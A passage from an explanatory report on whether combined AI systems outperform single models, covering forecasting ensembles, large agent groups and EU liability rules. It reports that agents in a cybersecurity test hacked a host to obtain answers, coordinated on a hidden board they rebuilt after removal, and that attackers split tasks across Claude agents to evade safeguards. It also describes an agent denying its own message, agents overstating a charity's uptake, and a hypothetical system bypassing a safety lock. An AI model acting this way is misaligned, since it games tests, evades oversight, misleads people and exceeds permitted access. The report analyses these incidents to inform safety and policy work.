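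The correlation leaves little to gain from averaging. Together with the scores and the models' average biases, it implies that the mean of the three forecasts would have scored about 0.150, which is better than the best single model's 0.161 but still far from the human community's score. Averaging an unlimited number of equally accurate and equally similar models would lower the score only to about 0.137.

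All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Because they all erred in the same direction, averaging their forecasts can't remove the bias.

Leaked answers complicate these results too. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence. On the remaining 414, the models scored between 0.212 and 0.248, compared with 0.100 for the human community. The filter probably also removes some questions that were just easy, but the error correlation was almost the same without the flagged questions.

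The table puts the three studies together. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the questions differ in difficulty.

| Study | Pool of models | Best single model | Human forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues, 31 questions | 0.20 (median of 12) | 0.15 | 0.19 (tournament) |
| Douven, 208 questions | 0.266 (mean of 15) | 0.273 | 0.132 (market) |
| Spiro, 568 questions | 0.150 (mean of 3, calculated) | 0.161 | 0.084 (community) |

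Newer agents can search for current information, which may make their forecasts more alike if they all find the same page. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared agents from four companies on the tournament's 104 matches. All four made the same top pick in 92% of matches, and their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting market's. In each of the other eight matches, one agent differed from the other three, and the betting odds were nearly even. A vote among these agents would therefore mostly have picked the market's favourite.

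### Bots against professional forecasters

The most useful recent evidence about pooled forecasts comes from FutureEval, a regular tournament that Metaculus runs for automated forecasters, or bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events in the following months. Metaculus also had ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, answer 99 of the same questions.

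Metaculus combines a team's forecasts by taking the median for yes-or-no questions and averaging the distributions for numeric questions. It picks the ten members of the bot team by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, which avoids choosing the best bots with hindsight.

The result is a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question that resolves as yes, it is

$$100 \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right),$$

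where each $p$ is the probability the team gave to yes. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. If the professionals said 60%, a score of −20 corresponds to a forecast of 49% from the bots, and a score of −1 to a forecast of 59.4%.

The bot team scored between −8.9 and −20.0 in the four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, then −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer. Neither 2026 score differs significantly from zero. The professionals' large 2025 lead is gone, though these results don't prove that the two teams are equal, since the interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

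It is less clear whether pooling beats the best single bot. In spring, the bot that had done best on the other questions scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Pooling seems to have helped a little, but Metaculus warns that the differences among these small teams are mostly noise. Larger teams did clearly worse. In summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Most of the additional bots were evidently too weak, or too similar to the others, to help.

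As individuals, the professionals kept an advantage over the bots in both seasons. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Their conditions were better in some ways. They had three days for each question, compared with an hour and a half for the bots. They could also read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

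The best single bot, spring winner GreeneiBot2, itself combines several runs and searches several news and research services, according to its developer. Another bot, nostreambot, takes the median of several companies' models and includes Grok because its errors are less correlated with the rest. A team of ten bots therefore combines systems that may already be pools, and many of them use the same models. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey all used a recent version of GPT-5, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

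Extra computation within one model may matter more than pooling. Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models with the same instructions, and the version that reasoned for longer scored higher in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, it averaged 11.3 points and the standard version 4.6. This scale uses the same kind of logarithm but compares each bot with all the other bots. The 6.7-point difference is larger than the two or three points by which small teams beat the best bot, although the opponents and some of the questions were different.

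### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is another ongoing comparison. Its human standard is the median forecast of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. It generates some questions automatically from data series such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, and takes the rest from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the benchmark's leading system was no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another language model then reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. On market questions, the system ranked above the superforecasters, which no system from a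 named team had done before. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives earlier Brier scores on these questions of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answer newer questions. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

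Market questions also come with a market price, which a system can copy as its forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on the leaderboard with the prices they had been given. After correction for the number of tests, none had beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The price pools many people's judgements, so a high score on these questions partly reflects human forecasting.

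Cassi's position doesn't show how much pooling contributes, because the system also differs from a single model in its searches, filters and final judge. xAI and Google DeepMind also had entries that could not be distinguished from the superforecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems, which gives a rough indication of those systems' total advantage.

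AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters in other competitions too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete on the same questions. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such agents.

### Whether pooling creates breadth

FutureEval's questions cover politics, economics, health, law, space, sport and a dozen other fields. A pool that forecasts well in all of them looks more general than the COVID-19 ensemble, which could only forecast one disease, but the pool's individual members are also more general than the ensemble's. In spring, Metaculus's own bots each ran one language model with one set of instructions, and the best of them answered nearly every question in every field. One of these bots, based on GPT-5.1, finished 18th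 of 173. Pooling its forecasts with those of other bots could make them more accurate, but it already covered the full range of fields on its own.

Pooling could still create breadth if some models were good at politics and poor at science while others were the opposite, but the available results don't show this pattern. In Spiro's study, the three models' average forecasts were too high in all five fields examined, by 7 percentage points in geopolitics and up to 25 in technology, so averaging the models together also gives overestimates in every field. Metaculus does suggest that a bot might be excellent in one niche but not be selected for the team because its overall score is low. Using such bots would require routing questions by topic, or at least weighting the bots differently for each topic.

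A better test would compare the pool with its member models in each of several fields that the developers had not prepared for. If the pool beat a simple baseline in a field where no member did, that would be evidence of a new ability. Douven's clean questions come closest to this test, because every individual model did worse than always answering 50% and the logistic regression did slightly better. But the questions weren't divided by field, and the improvement over always answering 50% was only 0.009.

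Forecasting also covers many subjects but involves only a few kinds of task. A bot that estimates the chance of a company going public doesn't have to write the prospectus. Even within forecasting, the good results mostly concern ordinary questions about what will happen. Alexander points out that it is not yet known how well AI systems handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash.

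### What hubs record about each contributor

Forecasting hubs keep each member's forecast separate from the pooled one. Every week, teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub uploaded a file to a public repository, with a probability distribution for each place and date. They also named the team and its members and explained their model's method. Automatic checks rejected files in the wrong format. Because the files stayed public, anyone could later score a team's forecasts or rebuild the ensemble without them.

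Metaculus stores forecasts under each bot's account. It opens a question to bots for an hour and a half, keeps the forecasts hidden, and scores the forecast each bot has in place when the question closes. It ranks bots by total score, so a bot can't reach the top with a few lucky answers. An account does not always represent the same system, because developers may change a bot's model or instructions during a season. Metaculus keeps its own bots unchanged for comparison. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a separate leaderboard on which major models answer with a fixed set of instructions, which makes it easier to attribute a score to the model.

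ForecastBench publishes an early ranking once at least 225 of a system's data questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. The system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission. Teams may stay anonymous.

These records show who forecast what, but a member's individual score is a poor guide to what it adds to the pool. Measuring its contribution requires recalculating the pool without it. In the example with offsetting errors, the forecaster who said 40% had the worst score of the three, but removing that forecast would raise the mean from 70% to 85% and worsen the mean's Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.23. In the example with shared errors, removing the same forecaster would improve the score from 0.25 to about 0.23.

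A hub can do that for the systems that submit to it, but not for the models inside them. GreeneiBot2's code is not public, and Metaculus repeats the developer's description of the bot without vouching that it explains the bot's success. If the bot's forecast is wrong, the hub's record identifies the bot but not whether the mistake came from a news search, one company's model or the rule that combined the runs.

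## Observations of agent collectives in use

Forecasting hubs score each member and their combined forecast on the same questions. Most groups of agents in use have no comparable scores, so observers can see what the group did but seldom what a single agent would have done with the same tools and computation. These cases are still worth examining because they include the largest groups of agents so far and some that nobody designed.

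### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce unlimited speeds within a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

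OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how staff divided the work between groups of agents, but not how agents divided it within a group. Agents could message others in their own group. Staff gave some groups the versions of the problem that require proving that fluids always stay smooth, and gave others the versions that require disproving it. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them that solution. Later, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that found the proof. People therefore did much of the coordinating. The agents in the successful group may have taken on different jobs, or most of them may have tried the whole problem in parallel.

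All of the agents ran on one internal model, which OpenAI replaced with a further-trained version during the run. Because the model was general, the result is not an example of narrow systems producing broader capability.

OpenAI does not report having tried a single agent with the same amount of computation, which would hardly be practical. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, an average of 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of 10,000 agents. One agent writing at the same speed as each of these would need about a hundred years.

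A more useful comparison would be 10,000 agents that cannot communicate. Suppose a single agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the proof. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

Copies of one model share blind spots, so the real figure would probably be lower. But many attempts can solve a very hard problem without any cooperation if someone can recognise the correct answer, which Lean makes possible. Without a run that uses many attempts and no cooperation, we can't tell how much of the result came from the messages and pooled ideas and how much from the number of attempts.

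Later results suggest that much of the capability comes from the model itself. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 open mathematics problems, apparently from the same model or a later version. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens. That is too few for another group of 10,000 agents, and about as many as each agent used on Navier–Stokes.

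Leech and colleagues count at least three results of the highest theoretical interest among the 372 that single agents produced. Single agents can therefore do mathematics of that standard, though they succeeded on fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems they tried. These results don't show whether a collective outperforms a single agent, because the two worked on different problems and OpenAI has not said whether a single agent ever tried Navier–Stokes.

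The agents also had a human strategy to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They had built flows with infinite speeds by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved ones, but the force this required was not smooth. The agents found a smooth one. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already used this strategy, with the help of several AI models, to prove a related result for fluids without viscosity after most of a year of slow progress. The 10,000 agents were faster, but they also had a newer model and several million dollars' worth of computation.

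### The AI Village

The AI Village is a much smaller group with far less direction. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI agents can do, gives agents from several companies a shared goal, a computer each, memory files, and a group chat. The goals last one to three weeks and have included reducing global poverty and opening online shops. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours a day.

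Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes what agents in the Village did over about a year. Some had recognisable habits, such as OpenAI o3's frequent use of spreadsheets, but the account reports no lasting division of labour. The agents wrote guides for newcomers but didn't direct newcomers to them, and they recorded lessons they later had to relearn. They can now search the Village's history, but it still doesn't function as a working memory.

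ScaleMAS, whose agents also share written notes, did much better, but its tasks had definite answers and its search favoured notes that other agents had already used. Kozobarich mentions a simulated world called TerraLingua, where agents' written records helped only when other agents read and reused them. Shared notes may therefore be of little use unless something leads agents to read them.

The agents' memory system adds to the trouble. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to save, and when its memory file grows too long, it writes a summary and continues from that. Doubts tend to get lost in this process. During the poverty project, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection, which the agents recorded as a sign that the tool was useful. By the end, they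 were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using it to check more than 100 million people.

A single agent with the same kind of memory might have made the same mistake, but another incident depended more clearly on the group. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.5 had noticed the message, and another agent produced the timestamped logs. The denial was so confident that others began to doubt the evidence, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information. The group did worse than its best member because discussion led it to doubt an answer that member already had right.

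Kozobarich says that the Village is not a controlled experiment. Nobody gave a single agent the same goals and number of working hours, so the failures don't show that one agent would have done better. Changes over time don't isolate the effect of adding agents either, because newer models joined over the same period that total working time rose from 8 to 216 agent-hours a day.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is larger than either of these groups but is hardly a team. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based forums, much as people do on Reddit. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as the largest lasting society of agents open to the public.

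*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the platform's home page, which listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. That is about one post for every two agents and four comments per agent, so many accounts may have done very little. Humans may also have controlled some of the activity. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the network, cites a security report that calls it "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control".

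*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether the agents' posting is social in the ordinary sense. It leaves open whether the network is a thin imitation of human social media, without sustained exchange, or whether agents have forms of social behaviour that differ sharply from human conversation. Neither explanation is evidence of a division of labour.

Moltbook also gives its agents no common task, so there is no group performance to compare with a single agent's. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* compares the agents to programmers who visit a question-and-answer site alongside their jobs. Most of the agents work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding agents. If they learn anything useful from one another, they should do that work better. A test would have to compare how well similar agents work for their owners with and without access to the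 network.

### Cooperation that nobody planned

In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model library used in HuggingGPT, to get the test answers. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some shared findings on a hidden message board. Anderson analysed the incident in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact. Anderson concludes that the board made the agents more capable, because some used what others had found and might have failed without it.

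This is the clearest case so far of agents extending what other agents could do without a person or an orchestrator arranging it. OpenAI at one point cleared the board without realizing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. The cooperation came partly from training, though. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents.

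It is less certain that the agents needed one another. Nobody has reported how the same agents would have done without the board. Comparing agents that used it with those that didn't would be misleading, because agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck and were unlikely to find the board unless they were already trying to cheat. In Anthropic's bug hunt, coordinating agents had no clear advantage per token on the same code. Anderson argues, without measurements, that coordination will matter more in real attacks, where defenders can respond and speed counts.

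OpenAI also ran these tests under unusual conditions, with monitoring switched off and models that were less likely to refuse such tasks. But the behaviour isn't confined to one company's models, as Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate runs during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

Anderson also discusses a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group divided the work among several Claude agents. Safeguards that might have stopped the campaign as a whole didn't stop the separate tasks. Dividing the work got around a refusal rather than a lack of skill. Since a single agent might have been able but unwilling to do the work, the case doesn't count as a new ability under the no-member test, though this doesn't lessen the harm.

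### How many businesses combine models

Combining models seems to be common in business, but the available figures come mostly from companies that benefit if customers believe it is. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) cites a report by F5, which sells software for managing network and application traffic. F5 claims that organisations use seven AI models on average and that 52% chain or orchestrate several. In a survey of 1,300 professionals by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, using several models was the norm, and teams chose between them according to the difficulty of the task, the cost and the speed. Both firms' respondents may be keener on AI than businesses in general.

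Spending data from Ramp, which provides business payment cards, fit the claim that buyers look for something cheaper than the best model. In August 2026, Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models. Its share of the tasks was probably even lower, since a more expensive model takes up a larger share of spending than of work. The 11% figure may partly reflect how new the model was, as Anthropic had released it in June.

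These numbers support the economic premise of the patchwork hypothesis, that cost keeps several kinds of model in use. They don't show that the combinations can do anything new, because the surveys don't separate two ways of using several models. One firm might send easy emails to a cheap model and hard contracts to an expensive one that could do both jobs. Another might chain models together to complete work that none of them could finish alone.

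### Whether any case is a patchwork AGI

None of these groups meets the criterion that Tomašev and colleagues propose, that a network routinely solve tasks beyond any of its agents, across enough domains to count as general. The Navier–Stokes group comes closest on difficulty, but it solved one problem in one field, and its members were already general. It also doesn't fit the weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work while people may do narrow jobs, because people at OpenAI chose the problem, split it up and redirected the agents.

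The Village once had almost exactly the arrangement that the weaker version describes. AI Digest gave the agents a way to ask people to do tasks in the physical world and encouraged them to think about how to use it. One agent proposed a worldwide artwork visible from a satellite, and another scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. The agents then added time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Within five minutes the plan had become too elaborate to carry out, and the agents could not settle on a feasible task.

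The message board fits one part of the criterion better, because the agents found one another and built on one another's results without direction. Even if none could have succeeded alone, they worked on only one kind of task, and all came from one developer.

A patchwork AGI is more likely to appear in business systems, because they connect different models and tools and handle many kinds of work. To look for one there, researchers would need to find out which tasks a company's combined system completes, then give each of its models those tasks separately, with the same tools and computation.

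## How existing law assigns responsibility for components

Suppose a company, A, sells an orchestrator that passes work to general-purpose models from three other companies, B, C and D. A heating company, E, uses the system to manage hot water in apartment buildings and keep its temperature within safe limits. When tenants in one building complain of cold water, the system gets past a lock on the building's controller. B's model locates the right page of the controller's manual, C's model finds that one maintenance command doesn't require a password, and D's model writes the code. The water then scalds a tenant. None of the three models got past such a lock in its developer's tests.

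Two kinds of law apply. Safety regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, sets out what companies must do to prevent harm, and authorities enforce it with fines. Liability law determines who must compensate people who are harmed. The European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so compensation in the EU depends on general product liability rules and national law.

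### Models and systems in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds the other components people need to use it, such as an interface. If that system can serve a variety of purposes, it is a general-purpose AI system.

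In the worked case, B, C and D are providers of models, because they develop the models and put them on the market under their own names. A is the provider of a system. E, which uses the system in its business, is a deployer.

Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission relies mainly on training computation. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, but an unusually versatile model that took less than $10^{23}$ FLOP does.

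Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. If B, C and D each used $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train a model, each must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, but not by pointing to its safeguards.

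These duties might not have prevented the accident, because they concern large-scale harm and each developer assesses its own model. A voluntary code of practice calls for developers to test a model with the kind of scaffolding and tools they expect people to use. But B may not know that A has combined B's model with C's and D's, and can't easily foresee every pool a customer might assemble.

B, C and D also owe A information. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document what the model can and can't do, and give that documentation to companies that build the model into their systems. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk. This duty gives A only limited help, because each provider's documentation describes only its own model. A could have received three accurate documents, each reporting that a model failed to get past a lock, and still have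 had no warning that the models could do it together.

### Whether an orchestrator counts as a model

The orchestrators described earlier were very small, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers usually started from an existing open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

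A common approximation for training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The threshold for A to become a model provider is a third of this, or $2.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If A trains the model on another 10 billion tokens to make it an orchestrator, it uses $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the threshold. If A didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, about 80 times what A used. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

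A could also train a small orchestrator from scratch, which would normally fall outside the definition if training took less than $10^{23}$ FLOP. Even above that threshold, a model that can only choose which other model to call would resemble the speech transcriber, since it performs one narrow task.

The more natural reading is that A provides a system rather than a model, though no court has decided the point. A might still count as a model provider under the exception for versatile models below the threshold, because the orchestrator and its pool can together write software, analyse contracts and plan repairs. A may also sell the combination as a single model, as Sakana AI does with Fugu. But most of that versatility belongs to the models in the pool, and connecting the orchestrator to them gives the system new abilities without changing the orchestrator's weights. The Commission gives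 examples of models inside and outside the definition, but none of them is an orchestrator.

The law bases the presumption of systemic risk for each model on the computation used to train that model, so the $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP used in total to train B's, C's and D's models don't count towards A's orchestrator.

However, A can acquire model-level duties without training anything. Suppose D is based outside the EU, supplies its model to A outside the EU, and has clearly ruled out the model's use in the EU. If A still builds the model into a system that it sells in the EU, the Commission considers A to be the model's provider. A would then have the documentation, copyright and, in this case, systemic-risk duties, even though it may never have seen the model's training data.

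The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training computation. In its Q&A on the Act, the Commission names scaffolding as one way a model below the threshold could pose such a risk. The law's criteria for designation include the tools a model can use. The Commission could therefore consider what a model does inside an orchestrated system, but it would be designating the model rather than the system. If it designated B's model, the extra duties would fall on B, even though A had built the combination.

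### When the assembled system is high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems meant to serve as safety components in the supply of heating, so E's use probably qualifies. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test it, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties apply to the whole system, so they fit the accident better than the rules for models do.

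A can't avoid them by treating the orchestrator and each model as separate products. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) proposes assessing components together if they jointly influence a decision. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, Wesley Horion, a lawyer at the firm, says he expects this to cover agentic and orchestrated systems. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), the draft still allows components to be assessed separately if they are genuinely separable. The models in the worked case are hardly separable, because each did one step of the same job.

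It is less obvious who the provider is. A sold a general tool, and E decided to use it for heating. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the answer depends on how A described its product:

- If A marketed the system for almost any purpose and didn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk from the start and A is its provider. A line in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.
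- If A clearly excluded such uses in all its materials, E changed the system's purpose by using it for heating. E then becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Article 25 of the Act makes E the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* page has the current wording, which lawmakers expanded in July 2026. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one by handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing.

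However, a company owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. In the worked case, A could escape both the provider's duties and the duty to assist E, and E would be responsible for a system it didn't design and might not be able to inspect. The rule makes sense as a way to discourage E from ignoring the restriction, but it leaves the company with the least technical knowledge to investigate how the three models behave together.

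Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or other component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added AI models to the list explicitly. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models aren't, so A would need an agreement even with the developer of an open general-purpose model that it had simply downloaded.

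If A is the provider, it can use these agreements to ask B, C and D to help test their models together. If E is the provider, it may not know who the suppliers are, just as Fugu's customers don't. E can make an agreement with A, but it is unclear whether it also needs one with B, C and D. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

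Responsibility is also harder to assign when the pool changes. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the Act with the changes marked, a change is a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Replacing C's model with a stronger one could qualify unless A had planned for it. If D updates its own model without telling A, the system changes although A has done nothing, and the definition doesn't settle who modified it.

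The Act addresses some harm from combinations. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes uses that result from a system's interaction with other AI systems, and the provider of a high-risk system must consider such misuse when assessing risks. But in the worked case, the interaction happened inside A's system during its ordinary work, so the general duty to identify foreseeable risks matters more.

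### What applies in December 2026

Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, which also apply to Article 25.

| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
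| Commission's power to enforce the rules for models | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed fields, including heating supply | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

If the accident happened in December 2026, B, C and D would have duties for their models, but A would have few duties for the system that caused the harm. The rules that fit the accident best would still be a year away. Systems sold before those rules start will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly, though an orchestrator whose developer keeps changing its pool may lose the exemption quickly.

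The Commission has already used its role in supervising models to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Sakana AI has so far avoided these questions for Fugu by not offering it in the EU. Its product page lists Fugu as unavailable in the European Economic Area while the company works towards compliance with the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and "EU-specific regulations". The page doesn't name the AI Act. Data protection alone could be difficult for an orchestrator, because one customer's request may go to several companies. Customers elsewhere can exclude particular models or providers from the pool for this reason.

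### Who compensates the tenant in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It explicitly covers AI and other software, including software that customers use over the internet (Covington, 2025). A person can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. E couldn't claim under the directive for its own damaged equipment, because it doesn't cover property used only for business.

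The tenant's simplest claim is against A, the manufacturer of the whole system. The tenant has to show that the system was defective, meaning it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. A system that gets past a safety lock to fix a complaint about cold water is probably defective. The tenant doesn't need to show which model was responsible.

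A claim against B, C or D is harder. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and made the finished product defective. A court deciding whether B's model was defective would consider how it could foreseeably affect, or be affected by, other products used with it. B could reply that finding a page in a manual is what a model should do. A component maker also isn't liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the product containing the component. This defence is strong when a dangerous capability arises from the combination, and the directive then puts most of the responsibility on A.

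Under joint and several liability, which applies only to companies that are each liable for the damage, the tenant can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then try to recover part of it from the others. If only A's system was defective, B, C and D owe the tenant nothing. The rule helps the tenant when a component was also defective, particularly if A has gone bankrupt. Agent Liability EU, a website on liability for AI agents, concludes that a claimant can recover from any party in the chain, which is too broad.

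Several rules make it easier to prove a claim. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. Companies can rebut all these presumptions.

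The presumption about complexity could well apply to an orchestrated system, because A's records may be the only evidence of which model did what. But presuming that A's system was defective doesn't establish that B's model was, so the rules help the tenant much more against A than against B. Until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, there are also fewer mandatory safety rules that A could have broken.

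A could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the system. This defence depends on what the most advanced accessible knowledge could have revealed, not on what A knew. Separate tests of B's, C's and D's models therefore wouldn't be enough, and A would have to show that tests of the assembled system could not have revealed the defect either. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. A could therefore be liable in Finland for an accident that would not make it liable in Germany.

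E is not normally a manufacturer under the directive, because it only used the system. E could become one if it substantially modified the system without A's involvement and then made it available to others. Otherwise the tenant would have to rely on national law, for example by arguing that E was negligent in letting software control water temperatures without an independent limit.

### How far the directive has become national law

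The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it open to dispute whether software counted as a product. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. An orchestrator that A first sold in the summer of 2026 could therefore fall under the new rules if A adds a powerful new model after that date.

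Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. When Reed Smith counted in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others, including Germany, Italy and Poland, had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, the tenant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

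National laws may also differ after that, although the directive mostly forbids countries from setting stricter or weaker rules. Finland and Sweden, for instance, have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to use the presumption about complexity. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

### Frontier laws in California and New York

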